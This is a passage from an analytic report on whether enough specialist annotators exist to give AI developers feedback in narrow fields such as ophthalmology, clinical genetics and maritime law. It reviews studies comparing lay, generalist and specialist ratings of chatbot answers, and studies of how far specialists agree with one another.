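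The ophthalmology workforce in the United States is also expected to shrink. *Ophthalmology Workforce Projections in the United States, 2020 to 2035* (2024) uses government data to project a loss of 2,650 full-time-equivalent ophthalmologists over the period. The AOA's *Optometry increasingly shoulders medical eye care as ophthalmology shrinks* (2026) gives this as a 12% fall in supply, alongside a 24% rise in demand. The AOA represents optometrists, who would gain from taking over some of the work, but its figures come from the same projection.

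Employers can also refuse to let specialists do this work. Almost three-quarters of the geneticists in the 2019 survey worked at academic medical centers, which commonly require staff to disclose paid outside work and sometimes to get permission for it. A hospital that is building its own AI tools has a reason to refuse. Professional bodies may also require disclosure. According to ACMG's *Leadership*, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics requires its committee and board members to file a conflict-of-interest disclosure every year for each role. The rule isn't aimed at AI work, but a geneticist who helps write clinical guidelines might not want to explain an AI laboratory's fee to the rest of the committee.

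Confidentiality limits what a willing specialist can contribute, especially the unusual cases that would teach a model most, because those are the easiest to recognise. MedArena, a Stanford website where clinicians compare AI models, asks them not to submit information that identifies patients, because the public connections to the models do not comply with US health privacy law. Clinicians can invent a case or disguise a real one. Disguising a case is easy for floaters and much harder for FOP, where a patient's age, country and diagnosis might be enough to identify them. Maritime lawyers have a similar problem, because colleagues may recognise a collision between two ships even when the details are changed.

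Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in maritime law. Members of the Maritime Law Association represent cargo interests, shipowners, insurers, lenders and government agencies, which are regularly on opposite sides of a claim. A lawyer who acts mainly for insurers may unintentionally write a rubric that favours them. The insurers may also not want their own lawyer to train a tool that shipowners will use against them. A laboratory could hire lawyers from each side, but it would then need more lawyers.

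A laboratory that excluded anyone with industry ties could lose most of the experts in a very small medical field. All the participants in the FOP guidelines completed a conflict-of-interest declaration, and Kaplan and colleagues took no pharmaceutical money for the project. But drug companies that want to test FOP treatments need advice from much the same 28 people.

Contract terms can prevent an organization from using its specialists' work. OpenAI and other large providers have barred customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. A hospital could have its ophthalmologists rank a commercial chatbot's answers, then find that it isn't allowed to train its own model on the results. Laboratories that use their own models' answers don't have this problem, so the terms mostly restrict universities and hospitals, where specialists might work for free.

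Lastly, the work is irregular. Bianet calls the system precarious even for its best-paid workers. Someone between jobs can take a project that starts on Monday and may end by Friday, but an ophthalmologist has usually booked patients weeks ahead. Short-notice work therefore favours people with gaps in their calendars, who may not be the people a laboratory most wants. This is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove with money. A laboratory could guarantee each specialist 50 hours a year at $500 an hour, which would cost $25,000 per specialist, and let them choose the hours.

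### MedArena as a test of donated time

Some specialists might help for free, out of curiosity or because they want safer models. MedArena gives an idea of how many. A clinician types in a question, reads answers from two randomly chosen models, and then picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. Only clinicians may take part. American users sign in through Doximity, a professional network that more than 80% of US doctors have joined, or give their national provider number. Users from other countries must also supply credentials, but the site doesn't verify them.

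*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site collected 1,571 preferences across 12 models from 357 users between early March and 1 November 2025. That is about 46 preferences a week, or 4.4 per user over the eight months.

The rate fell steeply during the period this average covers. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), an announcement from the university's AI institute, reports that the site already had more than 1,200 preferences from over 300 clinicians by late April. The first seven weeks therefore brought in about 170 preferences a week, and the following 27 weeks no more than about 14 a week. Fewer than 60 new users joined in those 27 weeks.

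At five minutes each, the 1,571 preferences represent only about 131 hours, or 22 minutes per user. Earlier calculations also assumed five minutes per preference pair, and that is close to the reading time here. The median preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the median rejected one 3,804, so a user had roughly 1,350 words to read before choosing, which takes five to six minutes at a normal reading speed.

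Those hours were also spread thinly across 106 subspecialties, with between three and four users in each on average. A quarter of the users were in internal medicine, family medicine or general practice. Most of the donated time would have been of little use for training a model on eye questions.

MedArena probably understates how much clinicians would contribute if someone asked them properly. Doctors on Doximity had not necessarily heard of the site. Users received only free answers and, after 20 preferences, a personal ranking of the models, and the average user stopped long before 20. By the autumn, several of the models were also no longer new. Other projects have found more people. MOOVE, another platform where clinicians evaluate medical models, has 736, and ophthalmologists have graded retinal photographs in very large numbers for earlier AI systems. The decline after April still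 suggests that most people came to MedArena out of curiosity and had little reason to return.

The United States had 1,044,078 active physicians in 2025, according to AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). MedArena's 357 users equal about one in 2,900 of that number, even counting the users who are nurse practitioners or foreign clinicians. The same share of US specialists would be six ophthalmologists or 0.5 clinical geneticists.

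### A supply estimate for each field

The formula is

hours per year = people in the field × share willing × hours per willing person

Apart from the headcounts, every input here is an assumption:

- **Share willing: 2%.** This is a guess. It is about sixty times MedArena's share, on the grounds that the work would be paid and that recruiters would approach people directly.
- **Hours per willing person: 50 a year.** This is also a guess, and amounts to about an hour a week with a short holiday.
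- **Use of the hours:** one laboratory gets all of them, and none go on training, checking or second opinions. This is optimistic.

If 2% of the people in a field each work 50 hours a year, the field supplies as many hours a year as it has people. Supply is proportional to the willing share, so a 1% share would halve it and a 4% share would double it. The last column instead gives the share of people who would have to agree to work to reach 2,750 hours in a year, which takes 55 people at 50 hours each.

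| Field | People | Hours if 1% are willing | Hours if 2% are willing | Hours if 4% are willing | Share needed for 2,750 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ophthalmologists, world | 275,551 | 137,776 | 275,551 | 551,102 | 0.02% |
| Ophthalmologists, US | 17,528 | 8,764 | 17,528 | 35,056 | 0.3% |
| Maritime lawyers, US | 2,200 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,400 | 2.5% |
| Clinical geneticists, US | 1,421 | 711 | 1,421 | 2,842 | 3.9% |
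| Medical biochemical geneticists, US | 151 | 76 | 151 | 302 | 36% |
| FOP experts, world | 28 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 196% |

Ophthalmology has more than enough specialists for the job. If only 1% of American ophthalmologists were willing to annotate, they could do three times the required work in a year, without help from the much larger number abroad. This conclusion would change only if the estimate of willingness were far too high.

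For maritime law and clinical genetics, the result depends on the assumed share of specialists who take part. Both fields fall short of 2,750 hours in a year at 2% and reach it at 4%, though genetics only barely does. Nobody has good evidence on whether the true share is nearer 1% or 4%, or on how much paying $500 an hour would change it. At 2%, geneticists would supply the hours in a little under two years, so a laboratory could wait, though waiting would suit rubrics better than preference pairs. Growth in the profession would not help much, because 2% of fifty new geneticists a year is one person.

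The optimistic assumption about how the hours are used matters a lot in these two fields. Getting seven opinions on every item, as in the earlier calculation to remedy poor agreement, would take 19,250 hours and 385 people. That is 2.2% of American ophthalmologists, 17.5% of the maritime lawyers and 27% of the clinical geneticists. If four competing laboratories each wanted their own 2,750 hours, they would together need 15% of the geneticists, though they could avoid this by buying the same data from one supplier.

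For FOP, it is better to count people than to use percentages, because 2% of the experts is about half a person. Each expert who agrees adds 50 hours, so all 28 would supply 1,400, about half of what the large job needs. If 1,000 preference pairs were enough, two willing experts could supply the 83 hours needed in a year.

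## How specialist feedback differs from lay and generalist feedback

A shortage of specialists matters less if cheaper annotators would pick the same answers. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, and most of the studies are small.

### What lay people miss

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". They rated 56% of the answers as high accuracy. The other 44%, whose grades were mostly "maybe" or "no", counted as low accuracy.

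The researchers then picked 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. They recruited lay people online, much as a lab recruits crowd annotators, and showed each person ten question-answer pairs without saying who wrote the answers. The main comparison uses 96 participants.

| Source of the answer | Share of ratings that called it valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Completeness, out of 5 |
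| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

A developer who trained on these votes would learn very little from most of them. If half of the AI answers are good, a "valid" vote raises the chance that an answer is good from 50% to only 52%. A "not valid" vote is more informative, raising the chance that an answer is bad to 72%, but participants would cast one for only about 9% of answers.

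The physicians' grades have a weakness too, because the physicians knew they were grading an AI. Three of them later graded the doctors' answers as well, and scored the AI's answers significantly lower on accuracy than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who couldn't see the source of each answer, found no significant difference. Some of the "low accuracy" answers were therefore probably better than that label suggests, and the lay participants who accepted them were probably less gullible than they seemed.

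Patients and physicians can also disagree about which answers are more accurate. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians found the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients found ChatGPT's more accurate. Both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. The split over accuracy is worse for training than random disagreement, because more patient votes would only make the reward model more confident in the patients' view.

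Lay people also miss things in conversations that require no medical knowledge. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into soothing, reframing and endorsing. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday on purpose, a chatbot can soothe by saying that this must hurt, reframe by suggesting that the sister may have been busy, or endorse by agreeing that it was deliberate. Endorsing is sometimes right, but it can also strengthen a mistaken grievance.

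Two trained annotators from a university counselling programme checked 60 GPT-5.6 answers to Reddit posts for these behaviours. About three lay adults rated each answer using a simplified version of the same checklist. The trained annotators agreed 30 times that some form of endorsing was present, and the majority of lay raters caught 18 of these (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters caught 86% of the soothing, but also reported it in 41% of the cases where both trained annotators saw none.

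These lay raters had a checklist of what to look for. Annotators who label preference pairs usually just say which answer is better, and such overall judgments revealed even less. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer each post once as a friend and once as a therapist. The friend version agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often, yet lay raters scored the two versions almost the same for helpfulness, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A reward model trained on these raters' preferences would learn almost no penalty for endorsing the user's explanation.

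The trained annotators were not a firm standard either, since their kappa for endorsing was only 0.40. The average lay score matched the average trained score about as well, at 0.41, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because averages are steadier than single ratings. The results still suggest that a few lay people with a specialist's checklist can together notice part of what a specialist sees, even though individual lay raters barely agreed with one another.

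### When a specialist is worth paying for

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared specialists with three cheaper kinds of annotator: 13 language models, crowd annotators, and the researchers themselves, three PhD students who were attentive but not expert in most of the topics. Each group classified the same political texts using written instructions, for example by deciding whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat.

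For two of the 14 topics, they also recruited five political scientists who worked in the area. Each labelled 20 texts, ten on which the language models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The table shows how often each group gave the same label as a specialist.

| Compared with a specialist | Texts where the models agreed | Texts where the models disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another specialist | 93% | 60% |
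| PhD students | 90% | 56% |
| Language models | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd annotators | 68% | 66% |

There were only two possible labels, so people tossing coins would agree about half the time.

On the texts where the models agreed, hiring specialists would have wasted a laboratory's money, because a careful student or a language model gave nearly the same labels as they did. Crowd annotators did much worse, which suggests that they lacked attention more than expertise.

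Specialists agreed with each other only 60% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed. If each text has a right answer and specialists make independent mistakes, each specialist is right about 72% of the time on these texts. A laboratory could save specialist-hours by having models label everything and sending specialists only the texts on which the models disagree. A single specialist's opinion is least reliable on those texts, so the laboratory would need several opinions on each or a better way to use the specialist.

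Clearer instructions may reduce disagreement among annotators. For one topic, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. If unclear rules cause much of the disagreement, a specialist's hour is probably better spent improving the rules than producing another dozen labels.

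These figures are rough because they come from only five specialists and 40 texts. On the difficult texts, the crowd annotators' 66% is higher than the specialists' agreement with one another, probably by chance.

The design also provides little evidence about the cases where a specialist is most valuable, when everyone else agrees and is wrong. A UN speech and the instructions contain nearly everything a reader needs to classify the speech. But the answer that told a patient with sudden floaters to wait a few weeks looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about retinal tears, and several models could approve it for the same reason. A laboratory that relies on agreement among models in medicine should therefore have specialists check a random sample of the agreed cases too. An ophthalmologist could check 300 pairs in 25 hours, enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about two and a half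 percentage points.

### Generalist professionals

Family doctors know much more about eyes than crowd annotators do, and they are far more numerous than ophthalmologists. It is less clear whether they judge answers as ophthalmologists would, because studies of generalists and specialists have produced conflicting results.

The most discouraging result comes from *ChatGPT as a Source for Patient Information on Patellofemoral Surgery*, in which four specialists gave ChatGPT's answers about kneecap operations an average of 29.3 points, while non-orthopaedic doctors and lay people gave them 35.3. These last two groups' scores were so similar that the researchers combined them. General medical training apparently did not make the doctors more critical here, though the study had only 17 raters, seven of them non-orthopaedic doctors.

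Specialists sometimes rate answers more generously than other clinicians do. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists gave answers about inflammatory bowel disease, some written by ChatGPT-4 and some by people, an average of 4.32 out of 5. Other clinicians gave them 3.95. The gap was widest for reliability, at 4.05 against 3.40. Perhaps the specialists knew the good answers were correct, while the other clinicians could tell only that they were plausible and marked them down to be safe. If so, feedback from generalists could discourage a model from giving correct but unfamiliar advice, which is a different error from letting bad advice through.

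*A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* gives the best case for using generalists. The subject was cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Ten non-specialist physicians and three cardiologists compared the custom model's answers with cardiologists' answers. The non-specialists preferred the model's answer 81.1% of the time, and the cardiologists 83.6%.

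The two groups had matching averages, but the groups may have chosen different answers to the same questions. With these totals, a typical non-specialist and a typical cardiologist could agree on anywhere from 65% to 97.5% of the questions. Non-specialists also differed from one another. One preferred the model's answer 31% of the time and another 97%, so a laboratory that hired only one could have got very different feedback depending on whom it chose.

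In ophthalmology, *Assessment of a Large Language Model’s Responses to Questions and Cases* compared ratings by specialists and trainees. Their accuracy scores differed, but both groups on average rated a chatbot's answers about glaucoma and the retina above answers written by specialists. Preference pairs record only which answer is better, so trainees might be adequate for labelling pairs even if their scores differ from those of specialists. However, these trainees had already chosen ophthalmology, so the finding may not extend to family doctors, who may have had only a few weeks of training in it.

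Specialists may also grade more strictly inside their own field than outside it. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) offers this as one explanation for why a panel of mostly internal medicine physicians gave answers about internal medicine a median validity score of 3, compared with 4 in most specialties. But answers about neurology and dermatology also got a 3, and familiarity with the field doesn't explain those scores.

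A laboratory deciding whether to hire family doctors needs to know how often they and ophthalmologists choose different answers to the same question, and which differences could hurt a patient. Group averages don't show this, but the laboratory could find out by having both groups label the same few hundred pairs of answers, which would take each doctor a few working days.

### What clinicians' preferences leave out

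Even clinicians' preferences are an incomplete guide to safety. On MOOVE, clinicians compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. A negative score means the answer is misleading or unsafe. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 preferences from 736 clinicians and found that models clinicians often preferred still failed on safety at substantial rates.

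A fuller analysis, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), covers 26,804 preferences. Clinicians gave their favourite model, GPT-OSS-120B, a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' Bradley-Terry scores were 0.82 and 0.73, which means that clinicians would choose the favourite over the runner-up only about 52% of the time. Some of the difference in safety may come from the questions, because clinicians in different specialties tested different models.

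Comparisons within a pair avoid this problem because the same clinician judged both answers to the same question. Elhassan and colleagues had 5,168 such comparisons with detailed scores. In 46% of them, the preferred answer was no better on harmlessness than the rejected one, and the researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

These figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because most of the 46% were ties. The preferred answer scored higher on harmlessness in 54% of comparisons, the same in 42% and lower in 4%. When clinicians thought one answer was safer, they preferred it about 93% of the time, and when they thought one was more accurate, they preferred it about 97% of the time. The larger problem is that a preference pair doesn't record whether either answer was safe.

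Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Length probably is a surface feature, and the preferred answers tended to be longer. But completeness often affects an answer's substance. The answer that told the patient with floaters to wait, for example, was dangerous mainly because of what it left out. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, so their separate contributions are hard to tell apart.

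Overall rankings can also hide fields in which models give dangerous answers. Clinicians found that 0.5% of answers about endocrinology were inaccurate or harmful, compared with 38% about pathology and 90% of those that involved reading an electrocardiogram. Models had to interpret an image in the electrocardiogram questions, and some fields had harder questions than others. Even so, a laboratory that pooled results from all the specialties would not know which ones most needed more feedback.

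Elhassan and colleagues suggest collecting both preferences and scores. They reverse the preference label when a clinician prefers one answer but scores the other as safer or more accurate, then fit the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed the models' ranking considerably, but it affects only the small share of pairs in which the preference contradicts the scores. It doesn't help with pairs in which both answers were bad, for which developers would have to use the scores themselves.

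Imperfect clinician feedback can still improve a model. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations by 241 clinicians to align and assess a 70-billion-parameter medical model. The hospital reports significant improvements over the base version on 11 measures, including safety. If each evaluation took five minutes, the total would be about 1,040 hours, or a little over four hours per clinician. This comparison with the base version doesn't show how much of the improvement cheaper annotators could have produced.

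### Learning from annotators of unequal skill

A laboratory that mixes crowd annotators, family doctors and ophthalmologists has to decide how much to trust each of their labels. The usual Bradley-Terry formula treats them all alike. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, described the difficulty of deciding whom to ask about what, and added a measure of reliability to the formula. If b is an annotator's reliability on a particular pair,

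P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (r(B) − r(A))))

When b is 1, this is the usual formula. An annotator with a b of 0 guesses, and one with a high b nearly always chooses the better answer.

Suppose answer B, which recommends a same-day examination, has a true score 1.5 higher than answer A's. Let b be 2 for an ophthalmologist, 1 for a family doctor and 0.2 for a crowd annotator. With these invented values, the formula gives the ophthalmologist a 95% chance of picking B, the family doctor 82% and the crowd annotator 57%.

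If annotators' errors are independent, it takes a majority vote of five family doctors or about 120 crowd annotators to match the ophthalmologist's reliability. At five minutes each, the crowd annotators would work ten hours in total. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost $100, while five minutes of the ophthalmologist's time costs about $42 at $500 an hour.

Annotators' errors are probably not independent. The lay people who accepted GPT-3's weaker answers seem to have made the same mistake, and more votes can't correct a shared mistake. An annotator who is regularly misled by fluent writing in effect has negative reliability on the pairs where this happens. The simulated annotators in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's experiments all had positive reliabilities, so the experiments did not test this problem.

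Those experiments trained software to balance a pole and to make a simulated figure walk. Each of four simulated annotators was most reliable for a different range of behaviour. When the training process chose an annotator at random for each comparison, the software earned an average reward of 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. Choosing the most reliable annotator each time raised the averages to 756 and 890, although balancing results varied a lot between runs.

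The process had a big advantage because it had exact figures for every annotator's reliability. Some comparisons also fell outside every annotator's expertise, just as neither a maritime lawyer nor an ophthalmologist might be able to fully judge a claim about a sailor's eye injury. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by comparing similar behaviours. This improved results on the walking task but worsened them on the balancing task unless they also favoured informative comparisons.

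A newer method estimates reliability from the labels themselves. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each annotator a weight w between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights while training the model. They assume that

P(annotator gives this label) = w × p + (1 − w) / K

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the label, and K is the number of possible labels. The formula treats an annotator as someone who judges as the model does with probability w and guesses the rest of the time.

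If the model is 90% sure an answer is unsafe, but an ophthalmologist with a weight of 0.9 and a crowd annotator with a weight of 0.1 both label it safe, the formula gives the ophthalmologist's label a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 / 2, or 0.14, and the crowd annotator's label a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 / 2, or 0.46. Because the crowd annotator's label could easily be a guess, the ophthalmologist's more surprising label pushes the model's probability towards "safe" about 30 times as hard. Both annotators' weights also fall a little because they contradicted the model, and would have risen if they had agreed with it.

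Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on labels from real crowd annotators who had marked Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, combining the 150 most accurate annotators with the 150 least accurate. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training and 96.3% for training on correct labels. On another dataset, whose annotators were about equally skilled, REALM made almost no difference. A mixture of specialists and crowd annotators should be closer to the first dataset.

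REALM would need more work before a laboratory could use it for RLHF. It trains a model to choose from a fixed list of labels, and the largest model in the tests had 780 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It also estimates reliability poorly when there are only two labels, as in a preference pair. On one set of two-choice questions, it gave a weight of only 0.28 to an annotator who was right 90% of the time.

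A simulation using those same questions, which cover everyday physical tasks, shows a less obvious risk. Two of the three simulated annotators were wrong nine times out of ten. With ordinary training, the model learned their errors and its accuracy fell to 26%, while with REALM it reached 76%. It was impossible to tell from the labels alone that the outnumbered annotator was right, so REALM must have relied on what the model had learned beforehand.

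That works for everyday tasks, but a model may have little information about FOP. If its output matches two family doctors' view that an injection into the muscle is safe for these patients, REALM could lower the weight of the one expert who disagrees. A laboratory could prevent this by setting the expert's weight by hand, or by estimating everyone's weight from old cases with known outcomes.

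## How far specialists agree with one another

Giving a specialist's labels extra weight makes sense only if another specialist would have given similar ones. Researchers have measured agreement between specialists in psychiatry, intensive care and ophthalmology, and it ranged from close to very poor.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answer invented messages, written as if by people with mental health problems. The messages covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. They also varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Three certified psychiatrists each rated all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,080 annotations. Each annotation had eight scores from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

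The table gives the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist's scores and for the average of all three. The last column shows how many psychiatrists would have to score each answer to reach a reliability of 0.75, estimated with the earlier formula for averaged ratings.

| What the psychiatrists scored | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
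| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned those topics. Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts lay 0.598 points from the psychiatrists' average, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. However, the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

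After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could still fail. C wanted answers to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 to which A gave a 4.

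Jafari and colleagues see this as a disagreement about values, but their rubric probably caused some of it. It defined a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. An answer that recommended a therapist but had no disclaimer fits half of each description. C seems to have scored such answers on the missing disclaimer and A on the referral. A rule for these cases might have brought their scores much closer, even if A and C still disagreed about whether chatbots ought to give disclaimers.

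The harm scores raise another doubt. C's were the highest, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw the most danger. On their rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Either C thought the answers were safer than the other two psychiatrists did, or C read the scale backwards, in which case the scores reflect a mistake rather than a clinical philosophy.

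### Whether more psychiatrists would help

In one sense, Jafari and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that a larger pool of annotators cannot resolve the disagreement. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability of all the scores taken together from 0.269 to 0.525, and averaging nine would raise it to about 0.77. For boundaries it would take 32 psychiatrists, more than the number of FOP experts in the guideline group.

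They are right that a steadier average would still not match anyone's idea of good care, but more psychiatrists would show how common each idea is. With only one psychiatrist per approach, we can't tell whether a view belongs to a school of thought or just to that psychiatrist. A third of American psychiatrists might share C's view of disclaimers, or hardly any might. The study's confidence intervals are narrow mostly because of the large number of answers, and they give little indication of how a fourth psychiatrist would have scored those answers.

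No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, either, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from tiredness or changes of mind. A better test would include several psychiatrists for each approach and have them rate some answers twice. If psychiatrists with the same declared approach agreed far more closely than those with different approaches, that would be strong evidence that the disagreement reflects rival schools.

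The low correlations also exaggerate the problem for preference pairs. Jafari and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that counts a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing even if they rank every answer in the same order, but a rater's strictness doesn't affect which of two answers they prefer. Most of the average scores were also near 4, so the answers may have been similar in quality, in which case even small disagreements would produce a low correlation.

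For boundaries, Jafari and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 and infer that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others tended to score it low. But alpha can be negative just because some raters are stricter than others. The intraclass correlation for the same scores was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores weakly rose and fell together. Jafari and colleagues have published the ratings, so someone could calculate how often the three psychiatrists would have put two answers in the same order. That number would be more useful for training with preference pairs than any in the table.

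### Intensive care, judged with hindsight

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. Five senior physicians labelled 930 half-hour windows from the hospital records of 94 intensive-care patients. At least two of them labelled each window independently, after reading the record of the patient's whole stay.

| What the physicians judged | Agreement | Labels kept after cross-checking |
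| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating | 0.985 | 99.0% |
| Acute problems | 0.980 | 95.2% |
| Actions to avoid as dangerous | 0.916 | 86.7% |
| Actions to recommend | 0.826 | 94.4% |

Shen and colleagues do not name the statistic behind their agreement figures. This hardly matters for the patient's condition. Physicians called 63% of windows stable, 22% deteriorating and 15% improving, so chance alone would produce about 47% agreement. Even if the reported 0.985 is simple percentage agreement, kappa would be about 0.97. A bigger concern is that the researchers discarded labels on which the physicians disagreed. If they calculated agreement afterwards, the figures overstate how much the physicians agreed.

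Much of the contrast with the psychiatrists probably comes from the task. Whether a patient is deteriorating is a matter of fact, whereas the psychiatrists were judging how good a reply was. The intensive-care physicians agreed least about which actions to recommend, the judgment most like rating a chatbot's advice.

Shen and colleagues also defined the task narrowly, asking only about critical interventions within the next hour and leaving out routine monitoring. Physicians sorted the treatments that patients had received into best practice (72%), acceptable (22%) and potentially harmful (5%). The final labels did not distinguish between the first two, so physicians who preferred different treatments could still agree. The researchers had also consulted the five physicians, among other clinicians, when designing the tasks, so the physicians probably started with a shared understanding of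 them.

Finally, the physicians could see from the record what happened to each patient later. If a patient's blood pressure collapsed at six o'clock, they could all tell that the small dip at three had mattered. The psychiatrists had only one message and one reply, and couldn't find out whether the person got help.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. One inexpensive experiment would be to hide the later record from the physicians for half of the windows and measure how much agreement falls.

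Hindsight could help with an ophthalmologist's labels too, but it has to be used carefully. Suppose the patient with flashes and floaters was examined that day and the retina was intact. An ophthalmologist who knows this might mark down the answer that recommended the exam, even though the advice was right given what was known at the time. Labeling with hindsight is also slow. Shen and colleagues say they covered only 94 stays mainly because of the cost of this kind of annotation.

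### Retinal photographs

A decade ago, Google researchers training software to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels, found that ophthalmologists disagreed with one another. The study concerned labels for photographs rather than written advice, and its models are now very old. It is still useful because the researchers measured how often ophthalmologists agreed with themselves, which Jafari and colleagues did not.

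In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. For one test set, eight ophthalmologists judged whether each patient needed a referral. An ophthalmologist who saw the same photograph again gave the same verdict 95.8% of the time, and two different ophthalmologists agreed 95.9% of the time.

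So an ophthalmologist disagreed with a colleague about as often as with their own earlier verdict. That is what slips and borderline cases would produce, and it leaves little room for rival schools. (The eight were not typical, since Gulshan and colleagues had invited the most self-consistent graders.)

The percentages are inflated because only 7.8% of the gradable photographs showed disease that needed a referral. Kappa would be roughly 0.7. Where the majority thought a referral was needed, average agreement was 77.7%, and all eight agreed on only 19.6% of the photographs, compared with 85.6% of the rest. Disagreement was therefore more common for the patients who most needed a correct verdict, as it may have been with the psychiatrists. Self-consistency may well have been lower on those photographs too, but Gulshan and colleagues give only the overall figure.

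A follow-up, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), tested whether discussion helps. Three retina specialists graded photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. By consensus, they judged 210 photographs to show moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote before the discussion had missed 25 of these, or 12%, and individually they had missed between 18% and 26%.

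Most of the errors involved something a person could point to in the image. Krause and colleagues found 193 differences between the consensus and the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists. In 36% of them the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and in 20% the dispute was about artifacts such as dust on the lens.

Some disagreements came from definitions instead. When grading diabetic swelling near the centre of the retina, some specialists flagged fatty deposits at up to twice the distance the protocol specified. The official scale also left it unclear how to grade some cases between moderate and severe disease. Once the three agreed on more precise definitions, many of their disputes disappeared. This suggests that a better rubric might also have brought psychiatrists A and C closer to agreement.

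Krause and colleagues settled disputes in this way for only 3,737 of the photographs used in development (0.22%), which they used to choose the model's settings. The model was about as accurate as individual specialists. It also had sharper images and more training data than its predecessor, so the improvement can't be attributed to the consensus grades alone.

Gulshan and colleagues similarly found that extra grades for each training photograph made no difference to the model. But its performance fell by 36% when the set used to measure and adjust it had one grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5. Random errors tend to cancel out over 100,000 training photographs. A laboratory with few ophthalmologists might therefore buy one opinion per preference pair for training and save second opinions for a small test set. That would not work if the ophthalmologists belonged to opposed schools,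 because their differences would not be random.

### What opposed schools do to a reward model

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the usual formula assumes annotators' personal biases are independent and scattered around scores that everyone shares. Psychiatrists from two different schools break that assumption, because members of the same school share biases.

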